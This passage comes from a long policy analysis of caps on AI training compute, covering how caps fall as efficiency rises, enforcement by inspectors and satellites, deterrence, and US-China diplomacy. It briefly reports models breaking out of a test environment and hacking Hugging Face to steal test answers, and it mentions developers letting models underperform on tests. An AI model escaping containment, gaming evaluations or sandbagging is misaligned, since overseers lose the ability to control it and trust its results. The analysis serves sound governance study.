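The deadline is probably earlier, because chips improve too. If the output of a 10 MW site grows as fast as Epoch AI's projections for Google's Omaha data centre imply, a cap that falls threefold a year would meet the rising detection limit after about a year and a half.

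Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". As a cap falls, satellite monitoring reaches this point first. Sales records and inspections then become less useful as smaller clusters become dangerous. A cap that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to enforce at first than one that starts at 10²⁴, but if it falls tenfold a year, it reaches 10²⁴ in three years.

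A cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP has even less room to fall. If it falls threefold a year, a single H100 running for a year could exceed it after a little over three years. If it falls tenfold a year, that point arrives in 18 months. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps rising, for example when a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers these efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse because people can't be made to forget a published method.

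### Why reporting thresholds rise instead

Regulators often hear the opposite advice, to raise their compute thresholds. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act provides for updating the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as technology develops but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues advised the European Commission's research centre that the threshold should rise to 10²⁶ FLOP.

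Their reason was that a reporting threshold is meant to identify frontier models. They suggested aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can examine only a limited number. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the law would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed the threshold by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

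The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. A reporting threshold that follows the frontier has to rise at that rate, whereas a cap that holds capability constant has to fall as algorithmic efficiency improves. If both started at 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency rose threefold a year, after three years the threshold would be about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP and the cap 3.7×10²³ FLOP, more than 3,000 times lower.

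Erben and colleagues say that rising efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but they would do so only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They also argue that a once-risky model may stop being risky as society adapts to its capabilities. That makes sense for a model that helps people write phishing emails, for example, since better filters can stop the emails. The argument is much less reassuring about the loss of control over superintelligence, which the proposed caps aim to prevent.

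A legislator who copied the EU's update procedure into a treaty would therefore need to change the procedure's objective. Otherwise, a technical committee could follow its instructions exactly and still keep raising a cap that should be falling.

### Three ways to lower a cap

The simplest design is a fixed schedule, such as dividing the cap by three every year. Negotiators set the schedule when they sign the treaty, so no one has to agree on a new number later, and companies can see the limit years ahead. Companies still need to know which date's cap applies to a run, because training can take six months, and a cap falling threefold a year would drop by a factor of 1.7 in that time. A sensible rule would apply the cap in force when the authority approved the run.

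The schedule can't adjust if algorithms improve faster or slower than the negotiators expected. Suppose the cap falls threefold a year but efficiency rises tenfold. After three years the cap is 27 times lower and methods are 1,000 times more efficient, so a legal model can match one that would have needed about 37 times the original cap when the schedule began. If the cap instead falls faster than efficiency rises, the best model that companies can legally train gets weaker each year, and they will press their governments to leave the treaty.

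A formula tied to measured efficiency could correct such errors. The authority would divide the original cap by the total efficiency gain since the treaty began. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly propose lowering the threshold as models reach a given performance with less compute. But the decision would still be political, because whoever chose the benchmarks and the statistical method would largely determine the cap. For example, the sixfold and twentyfold results attributed to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would produce caps that differ by a factor of more than three after one year and more than ten after two.

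Progress also comes in jumps, which makes it hard to choose a formula for the cap. A formula that responded to every new model would have cut the cap sharply after GPT-5, while one that averaged over several years would leave the cap too high after a real breakthrough. Either way, companies would have trouble planning. They would also have a strong reason to hide efficient methods or let their models do badly on tests, since good results would lower everyone's cap.

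An indexed cap also depends on testing finished models, which a compute cap was supposed to make unnecessary. This is less of a problem than it would be under a direct cap on capabilities, because the authority doesn't have to evaluate each model before permitting it. But the formula can account for a breakthrough only after someone has used it to train a model, and that model may be the one the cap should have prevented.

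The tests are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers can also tune models to benchmarks, which makes efficiency seem to rise faster than it does in ordinary use.

Controlled experiments, which train the same model with and without a new method, are one way to get better data. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could fund them, but say they are prohibitively expensive at the frontier. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would make them affordable, because an authority could test dozens of methods at the full permitted size for around a million dollars a run.

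The remaining design gives the decision to a technical body. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this for the EU threshold, because permanent staff can build expertise and react to a breakthrough without waiting for the next review. They accept that it makes the rules less predictable. To help companies plan, the body could publish the range it expects for future thresholds and wait a minimum time between changes, except in emergencies. Developers might still try to influence the body by choosing what to disclose and when.

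In a treaty, the body's independence would depend on the governments behind it. Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to be changed after the agreement takes effect, and want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties so that they can be made quickly. If a change requires the consent of both the United States and China, either can block a reduction that would hurt its own companies, and the cap stays the same while algorithms improve.

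A better arrangement would combine a schedule with a technical body. The cap would fall each year by default, the body could speed up the reductions after a breakthrough, and both governments would have to agree to slow them down. If they deadlocked, the cap would keep falling instead of freezing. Enforcement would still be a problem, because the more accurately the cap tracks efficiency, the sooner it drops below the level that can be enforced with inspectors and satellites.

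### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues would try to stop efficiency from rising. Their treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on improving distributed training. Governments would outlaw this research and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. Supervised training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement.

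If this worked, a fixed cap would keep limiting AI to about the same capabilities. MIRI also expects that predictions from scaling laws would become more reliable once algorithms and data stopped improving, which would help negotiators choose the cap. Even if restrictions only reduced the yearly gain from tenfold to 1.5-fold, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than six years to fall to the detection limit, instead of 1.1. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

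The restrictions couldn't undo progress made before the treaty started. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match a run of 3×10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP using the methods available when the proposal was written. MIRI acknowledges that, besides gambling on the 10²⁴ cap, it is also gambling that unsupervised runs of up to 10²² FLOP are too small to produce superintelligence, even with methods developed illegally.

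Ideas are much harder to control than chips, because inspectors can't count or track them. A method that halves the compute needed for training might fit in an email. Barnett lists several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate. A government might run a classified research programme, and a government without one might be unable to prove it, because it won't let rivals into its secret facilities. He thinks it helps somewhat that few people can advance the frontier, since their disappearance into a secret programme might attract attention.

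Automating research weakens that advantage. Cotra reports informal estimates from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, but if AI multiplies researchers' output even a few times, a secret programme needs fewer people, so fewer people know about it. Barnett concludes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

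A research ban also raises a serious objection on grounds of freedom, because it restricts what people may investigate, write down and tell each other, while a training limit restricts what they do with expensive machines. There is some precedent in American law, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. But few people outside weapons laboratories need to design a warhead, while universities and companies all over the world work openly on training models with less compute. The same discovery might help a hospital, save electricity and bring superintelligence closer.

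Scher and colleagues say their restrictions are narrowly targeted, and MIRI would allow exemptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. They also admit the agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. That risk seems especially real for the research ban, because officials would have to question scientists about their work and decide which ideas were too general to pursue. A government could easily use the same powers against critics. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger may still think the ban worthwhile, but it demands much more than a limit on data centres.

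A less intrusive option is to limit the compute that researchers use for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's 80% figure. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, and he concludes that the evidence favours regulations that restrict research compute.

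By that equation, cutting a company's capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 15%, the limit that the AI Futures Project proposed, would roughly halve the rate of progress if labour stayed the same. The effect could be larger, because AI systems that do research also need chips, so the limit could reduce labour too. An auditor could check such a limit from logs of chip-hours without reading scientists' papers or questioning them about their ideas. The cap on training compute would still have to keep falling, because developers could train more capable models under a fixed cap as algorithms improved. If efficiency would otherwise rise tenfold a year, it would still rise about threefold.

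## Whether a cap can bind before chip-level enforcement exists

A cap can bind without being impossible to break. It binds if the parties able to exceed it decide that trying isn't worth the risk. People who think governments could achieve this now, with inspectors, records and satellites, rely on four claims:

1. Most of the compute that could break the cap is at sites and companies the authority can identify.
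2. The authority can check what happens at those sites, or switch the machines off, without trusting the chips.
3. The chips that stay hidden are too few, or too exposed, to break the cap before someone finds them.
4. A violator who gets caught loses more than the violation was worth.

How well each claim holds up depends on the level of the cap and on who has to obey it.

### Chips the authority can find

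Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A holding needs 32,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, so the remaining 5.9 million could make up at most about 180 such holdings, and an authority could identify that many owners. But reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes only 32 H100-equivalents, so the same chips could make up more than 180,000 holdings. Whatever the cap, most of the compute therefore belongs to known owners, but an authority may not know most of the parties that could break a low cap.

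Checking the known sites may not need new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI agents could help inspectors search them.

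The AI Frontiers essay replies to sceptics who think a slowdown has to wait for years of research. They believe governments would accept only checks that protect their companies' secrets, and that the tools for this are not yet robust. A government could defeat these tools by extracting secret keys from the hardware or by using a laser to flip bits in a chip. Human inspectors don't rely on the chip's security, but they do see the secrets. The essay argues that states can steal most of those secrets anyway, through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs.

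Whole-lab inspection looks strong against a company hiding a training run from its own government, because many employees would have to keep their messages, logs and stories consistent. It is weaker against a state laboratory, where the people who keep the records may be under orders to falsify them. The reply about secrets is also inadequate, because stealing some of a rival's methods is harder than reading all of them by legal right, and a government with hidden chips would especially want efficient training methods.

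If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can have it switched off and verify that it stays off. Barnett points out that people then lose the use of existing models too.

How much enforcement would disrupt normal use of the chips depends on the cap. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, an owner could keep serving customers on small groups of chips joined by slow connections, because no group could break the cap by itself. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for nearly everything the chips did or shut them down.

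A partial shutdown might be less disruptive than it sounds. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so the company could switch off many of its chips and keep serving its customers. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the remaining chips were used only to serve customers.

### Chips that stay hidden

As the cap falls, the claim about hidden chips is the first to fail. Satellite searches can probably find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is good enough for a cap of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP if investigators can count on finding a run within 90 days, or about 3×10²⁶ FLOP if a run could stay hidden for a year. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide enough chips to break even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP if it hid them well.

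At a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the claim is probably true of companies and doubtful for a determined major power. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is false for almost anyone who can buy a few servers and keep them secret. As the cap falls, the claim about known owners weakens next, because many small holdings start to matter. Supervision of declared sites remains workable longest, though it gets steadily more expensive.

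Searching for hidden chips is less hopeless if the authority tracks every new chip from the factory, because hidden capacity then can't grow and investigators can keep looking for the same old chips for years. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn against putting all research effort into detection just because it is the weakest part, since progress may be easier on the other tasks. That seems right for a high cap, but under a low cap, better supervision of declared sites does nothing about a violator who never declared a site.

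### What a violator stands to lose

Suppose a company expects a forbidden model to earn it $2 billion, and the fine is $10 billion (both numbers are invented). If the authority discovers the run after the company has already made its $2 billion, the chance of detection must be above 20% for the expected fine to exceed the profit and deter the company. If inspectors catch the run before it finishes, the company also loses the $2 billion, so a chance above about 17% is enough.

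A violator who cares only about the average outcome is deterred if the chance of being caught after the run exceeds gain ÷ penalty. If detection would come in time to stop the run, the chance only has to exceed gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

| Invented case | Gain | Penalty | Chance needed if detection comes late | Chance needed if it comes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, large fine | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% | 17% |
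| Company, small fine | $2 billion | $100 million | No chance is high enough | 95% |
| Government seeking a military lead | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | No chance is high enough | 50% |

Timing matters most when the gain from breaking the cap is large compared with the penalty. A fine that arrives a year later can deter a company, but it may not deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage. If that government is right, other countries may no longer be able to punish it.

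A lower cap also reduces the chance of detecting a violation. If that chance were 60% for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and 5% for a run of 10²⁴, the expected fine would be $6 billion for the larger run and $500 million for the smaller. The smaller run would normally be worth less too, but under a strict cap every law-abiding rival has to stay below 10²⁴, so a model trained with slightly more compute could be worth a lot.

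The violator also has to believe that someone will impose the penalty. If the company in the first case expects the government to back down half the time, the chance of late detection has to be 40% instead of 20% to deter it. Barnett thinks an international agreement needs credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases, but admits that leaders might not be willing to commit to that. He adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to act against others. This is plausible when they sign the agreement, but elections and coups can replace them with leaders who are less worried about AI.

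Punishment also can't undo a dangerous model that has already been trained, even if the penalty is heavy and reliably enforced. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, that ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all.

### One government and its own companies

All four claims are easiest to defend when a government caps the training compute of companies on its own territory. It can demand documents, search buildings, imprison executives and fine companies a share of their turnover. To profit from their models, the companies also have to sell or use them, which gives customers, competitors and staff a chance to notice a model that is suspiciously good.

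The American government has already shown that it can hold back leading developers at short notice. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.6's general release and limit access to it. These cases are evidence of political power, but little evidence that the government could verify compliance with a compute cap, because training runs, unlike model sales, happen out of public view.

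Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require its companies to slow down today, with little setup time. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal.

The main objection is that a country that caps only itself gives its rival the lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", makes this argument bluntly in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He says the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", and that requiring government approval for AI models, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs, could lose the race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that he made a similar complaint about the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that the country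 would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

Sacks's argument applies with more force to compute caps, which he was not discussing, because a cap stops companies from training a model instead of delaying its release. Scher and colleagues at MIRI broadly agree with him about the size of the lead, estimating that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They conclude that the United States needs an agreement with China, while Sacks concludes that it should keep developing AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that its own proposed limit on capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which is longer than either estimate of the lead.

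How much of its lead over China the United States would lose under a domestic cap depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American models. *America First* questions the assumption that China would overtake the United States without a global agreement, and argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, a cap that slows the American companies would slow them too. But Chinese companies would not stop at an American cap, so a cap meant to prevent superintelligence can't remain purely domestic for long.

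### A group of allies

If allies joined the cap, a company couldn't move a forbidden training run to a friendly country. The participating countries would also control most of the supply of new chips, because the key suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. These governments could block chip sales to countries that don't accept inspections.

The group would have to include the United States. European and Asian governments could cap training in their own data centres, but most of the world's computing capacity belongs to five American companies, which could train elsewhere.

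A chip embargo would not keep Chinese developers below any currently proposed cap, because China already has enough chips to exceed it. Roughly 10% of the chip capacity sold since 2022 is in China, or about two million H100-equivalents. If one run could use them all, it would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in six days. An embargo would still limit how far Chinese developers could scale over the following years, because Huawei makes too few chips to replace the lost supply soon.

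### The United States and China

An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the compute and remove each side's fear that the other will win if it holds back. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before their September 2026 summit that the two could jointly create the time needed for research on controlling AI. Barnett sees a precedent in the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust. AI Frontiers likewise points out that Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads for more than two decades.

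The precedent suggests that rivals can admit inspectors. It is less helpful on hidden capacity, because nobody can copy a warhead over the internet, and a warhead doesn't become more powerful each year as published methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain how the two countries would verify each other's domestic enforcement, where most of the distrust would arise. Military data centres would be particularly hard to inspect, because even an honest government might refuse to open them.

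Nobody can meaningfully fine either country, so the most believable penalty is that the other one resumes training. That threat works if both governments value the agreement and violations are discovered early. If a secret run takes weeks and the other side needs a year to find it, the threat fails because the violator already has its model and the honest party has lost a year. A hidden site of 32,000 H100-equivalents could reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under nine hours, but would need a full year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give the other side's intelligence services a reasonable chance of finding the site.

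Diplomats have not come close to agreeing on a cap. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents but no major breakthroughs. Such a channel is far short of letting Chinese inspectors into an American AI company. Working groups like these could later discuss inspections, and Barnett recommends starting with something modest, such as exchanging the locations of major data centres.

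### States outside any agreement

A country that never signs doesn't have to declare anything to the authority or give it access. Other governments can still monitor that country by satellite, recruit informants, and trace what it buys. They can also withhold chips, impose sanctions, and refuse visas. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state by these means, and to disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere if it has to. Without such enforcement, they think the next-closest country would catch up with the frontier in a couple of years.

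The height of the cap determines how many of these countries matter. Under the high cap, the coalition might have to worry about a handful of governments with large data centres, but under the low one, a single university cluster of 1,000 H100s in an uncooperative country would be enough to concern it. Barnett thinks the coalition could handle a few holdouts with diplomacy, economic pressure or threats, but that the regime could become unworkable if they had enough untracked hardware.

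AI Frontiers offers sabotage as a fallback if the United States or China refuses inspections or later withdraws from them. The other country could disrupt chip suppliers, corrupt training data or attack the chips with malware, as the Stuxnet virus attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. These methods might slow a project, but only if intelligence agencies have already located it. They also invite retaliation. A cap that depended on sabotage would give governments an excuse to attack any data centre they disliked.

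### The employees' letter and Washington's response

Some employees of the companies a cap would restrain support some means of slowing AI development. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and Simon Willison reports 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

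The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet or mention a compute cap. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to don't want a pause, but want to be able to slow down later. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that acceleration may at some point become so high that the world needs to pace it.

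These companies have reason to ask for government help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone cooperated. A credibly enforced cap would change those incentives. Competitors that agree among themselves to limit output may also break antitrust law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver in September when he called for the industry to slow down. He also promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match this, and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should slow down.

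President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He conceded that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says that Trump's allies dismiss the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, and that a divided Congress is unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

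A cap could protect today's leading developers from newcomers, so it is reasonable to ask whether support for one is self-interested. But the reporting thresholds now in force apply mainly to large developers, and a hard cap would most constrain the companies with the most chips. A permanent exemption for one approved laboratory would be a much stronger reason to suspect self-interest.

The government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In August it finalised a framework for testing frontier models but kept the text secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The companies are to set up four layers of checks on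 themselves, some carried out by outside evaluators and independent board-level overseers. The accord's text leaves room for later laws, and Amodei called it only "a start".

None of this limits training. But the outside evaluators could help with a later cap if the companies let them examine compute logs, since they would already know how each company keeps its records. A moral commitment carries no penalty, so it can't make the fourth claim true, that violators lose more than they gain.

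### What to build first

Supporters of limits disagree about where to begin. Scher and colleagues would first move chips into supervised facilities and develop chip mechanisms later. They concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist and sketch stages that would lead up to it. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* also puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. But Lifland and colleagues, from the same group, now think that domestic rules may be a better start. They propose four options, and suggest adopting them roughly in this order but choosing only one of the middle two:

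- a temporary pause, enforced for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research that the companies publish
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors

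The last option would let companies advance when they could show it was safe, but it would require the most preparation and judgement. For example, a limit of less than 1% existential risk per month would allow about 11% over a year, so the choice of number would matter a great deal.

None of the four is a cap on training compute, but the auditors and records they require would make one easier to enforce. Dean and Larsen add that even before any law exists, audited disclosures could let a company that slows down voluntarily prove it to its competitors. This approach starts with the companies that are easiest to find and leaves hidden chips for later. MIRI's approach addresses hidden chips early but needs an international agreement before it can do much.

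A government could do both kinds of preparation at once. Barnett recommends steering small buyers towards renting chips through the cloud, so that the hardware stays in large data centres. He also recommends selling chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept inspections later, and suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants.

A government would do better to open its chip registry before it announces a cap, while owners still have little reason to lie, because countries may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. If it announces a cap in 2026 but the cap and the registry both start in 2029, everyone has three years to hide hardware.

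### What waiting costs

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The reversible ones include corporate lobbying, refusal to accept international verification and unwillingness to punish violators. The nearly irreversible ones include better algorithms, new ways of building AI, and the creation or release of a dangerous model.

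Waiting for better politics carries a serious risk. A new president could reverse a refusal to negotiate in a day, but could not withdraw training methods published in the meantime. Once a dangerous model exists, the authority would also have to control how people use small machines, as well as how they train on large ones, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while running it takes only a few.

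Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early for that reason. Taken alone, that argument would justify a cap at any time, whatever the evidence. Imposing a cap too soon also does harm. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, damage to industry and financial markets, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these downsides because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance far lower could reasonably reject the cap and still support Barnett's preparations, which he describes as infrastructure and not a halt. Registering chips is a minor burden if the danger turns out to be small, and trying to find them several years later may not work.

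### A high cap now or a strict cap with chips switched off

A government that wanted to act with existing tools would face a choice between the two ends of the current range:

| | Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents needed to break it in a year | 32,000 | 32 |
| Supervision of known sites | Audits, inspectors and slow connections between groups of chips | Checks on nearly every chip-hour, or chips switched off |
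| Hidden sites | Hard to hide, except perhaps for a major power | Mostly too small to find |
| Countries outside the agreement | A few could break it | Many could break it |
| What has to be true for it to protect people | Dangerous models need more than 10²⁷ FLOP | Violators stay rare although detection is unlikely |

The high cap could probably bind private companies in a country with a functioning legal system, and perhaps the United States and China if both accepted inspectors. It is much less certain that the cap would make anyone safer. Aguirre, who proposed a cap at this level, intended it only as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. If the authority lowered the cap to keep up with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, remote searches would be adequate for about six months if a hidden run could last a year, or about 13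 months if it could last only 90 days.

The strict cap offers more protection against the large companies, which build the most capable models. Inspectors could enforce it at declared sites by having research chips switched off and watching the rest closely. The cap could not reliably bind a small secret project, so its supporters have to argue that a hidden group with a few hundred chips is much less dangerous than an open race between companies with millions. That argument is reasonable while the best methods stay within a few companies, but it gets weaker as those methods spread.

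A high cap that gives inspectors the legal power to switch off chips would be a sensible compromise. Companies could keep working below the cap, and the authority could lower the cap at declared sites as soon as evidence of danger appeared, without waiting for engineers to finish a new chip. Everyone would have to agree in advance on who decides to use that power and how much notice companies get, because a government that started negotiating only then would lose the weeks in which a shutdown could still prevent the training run.
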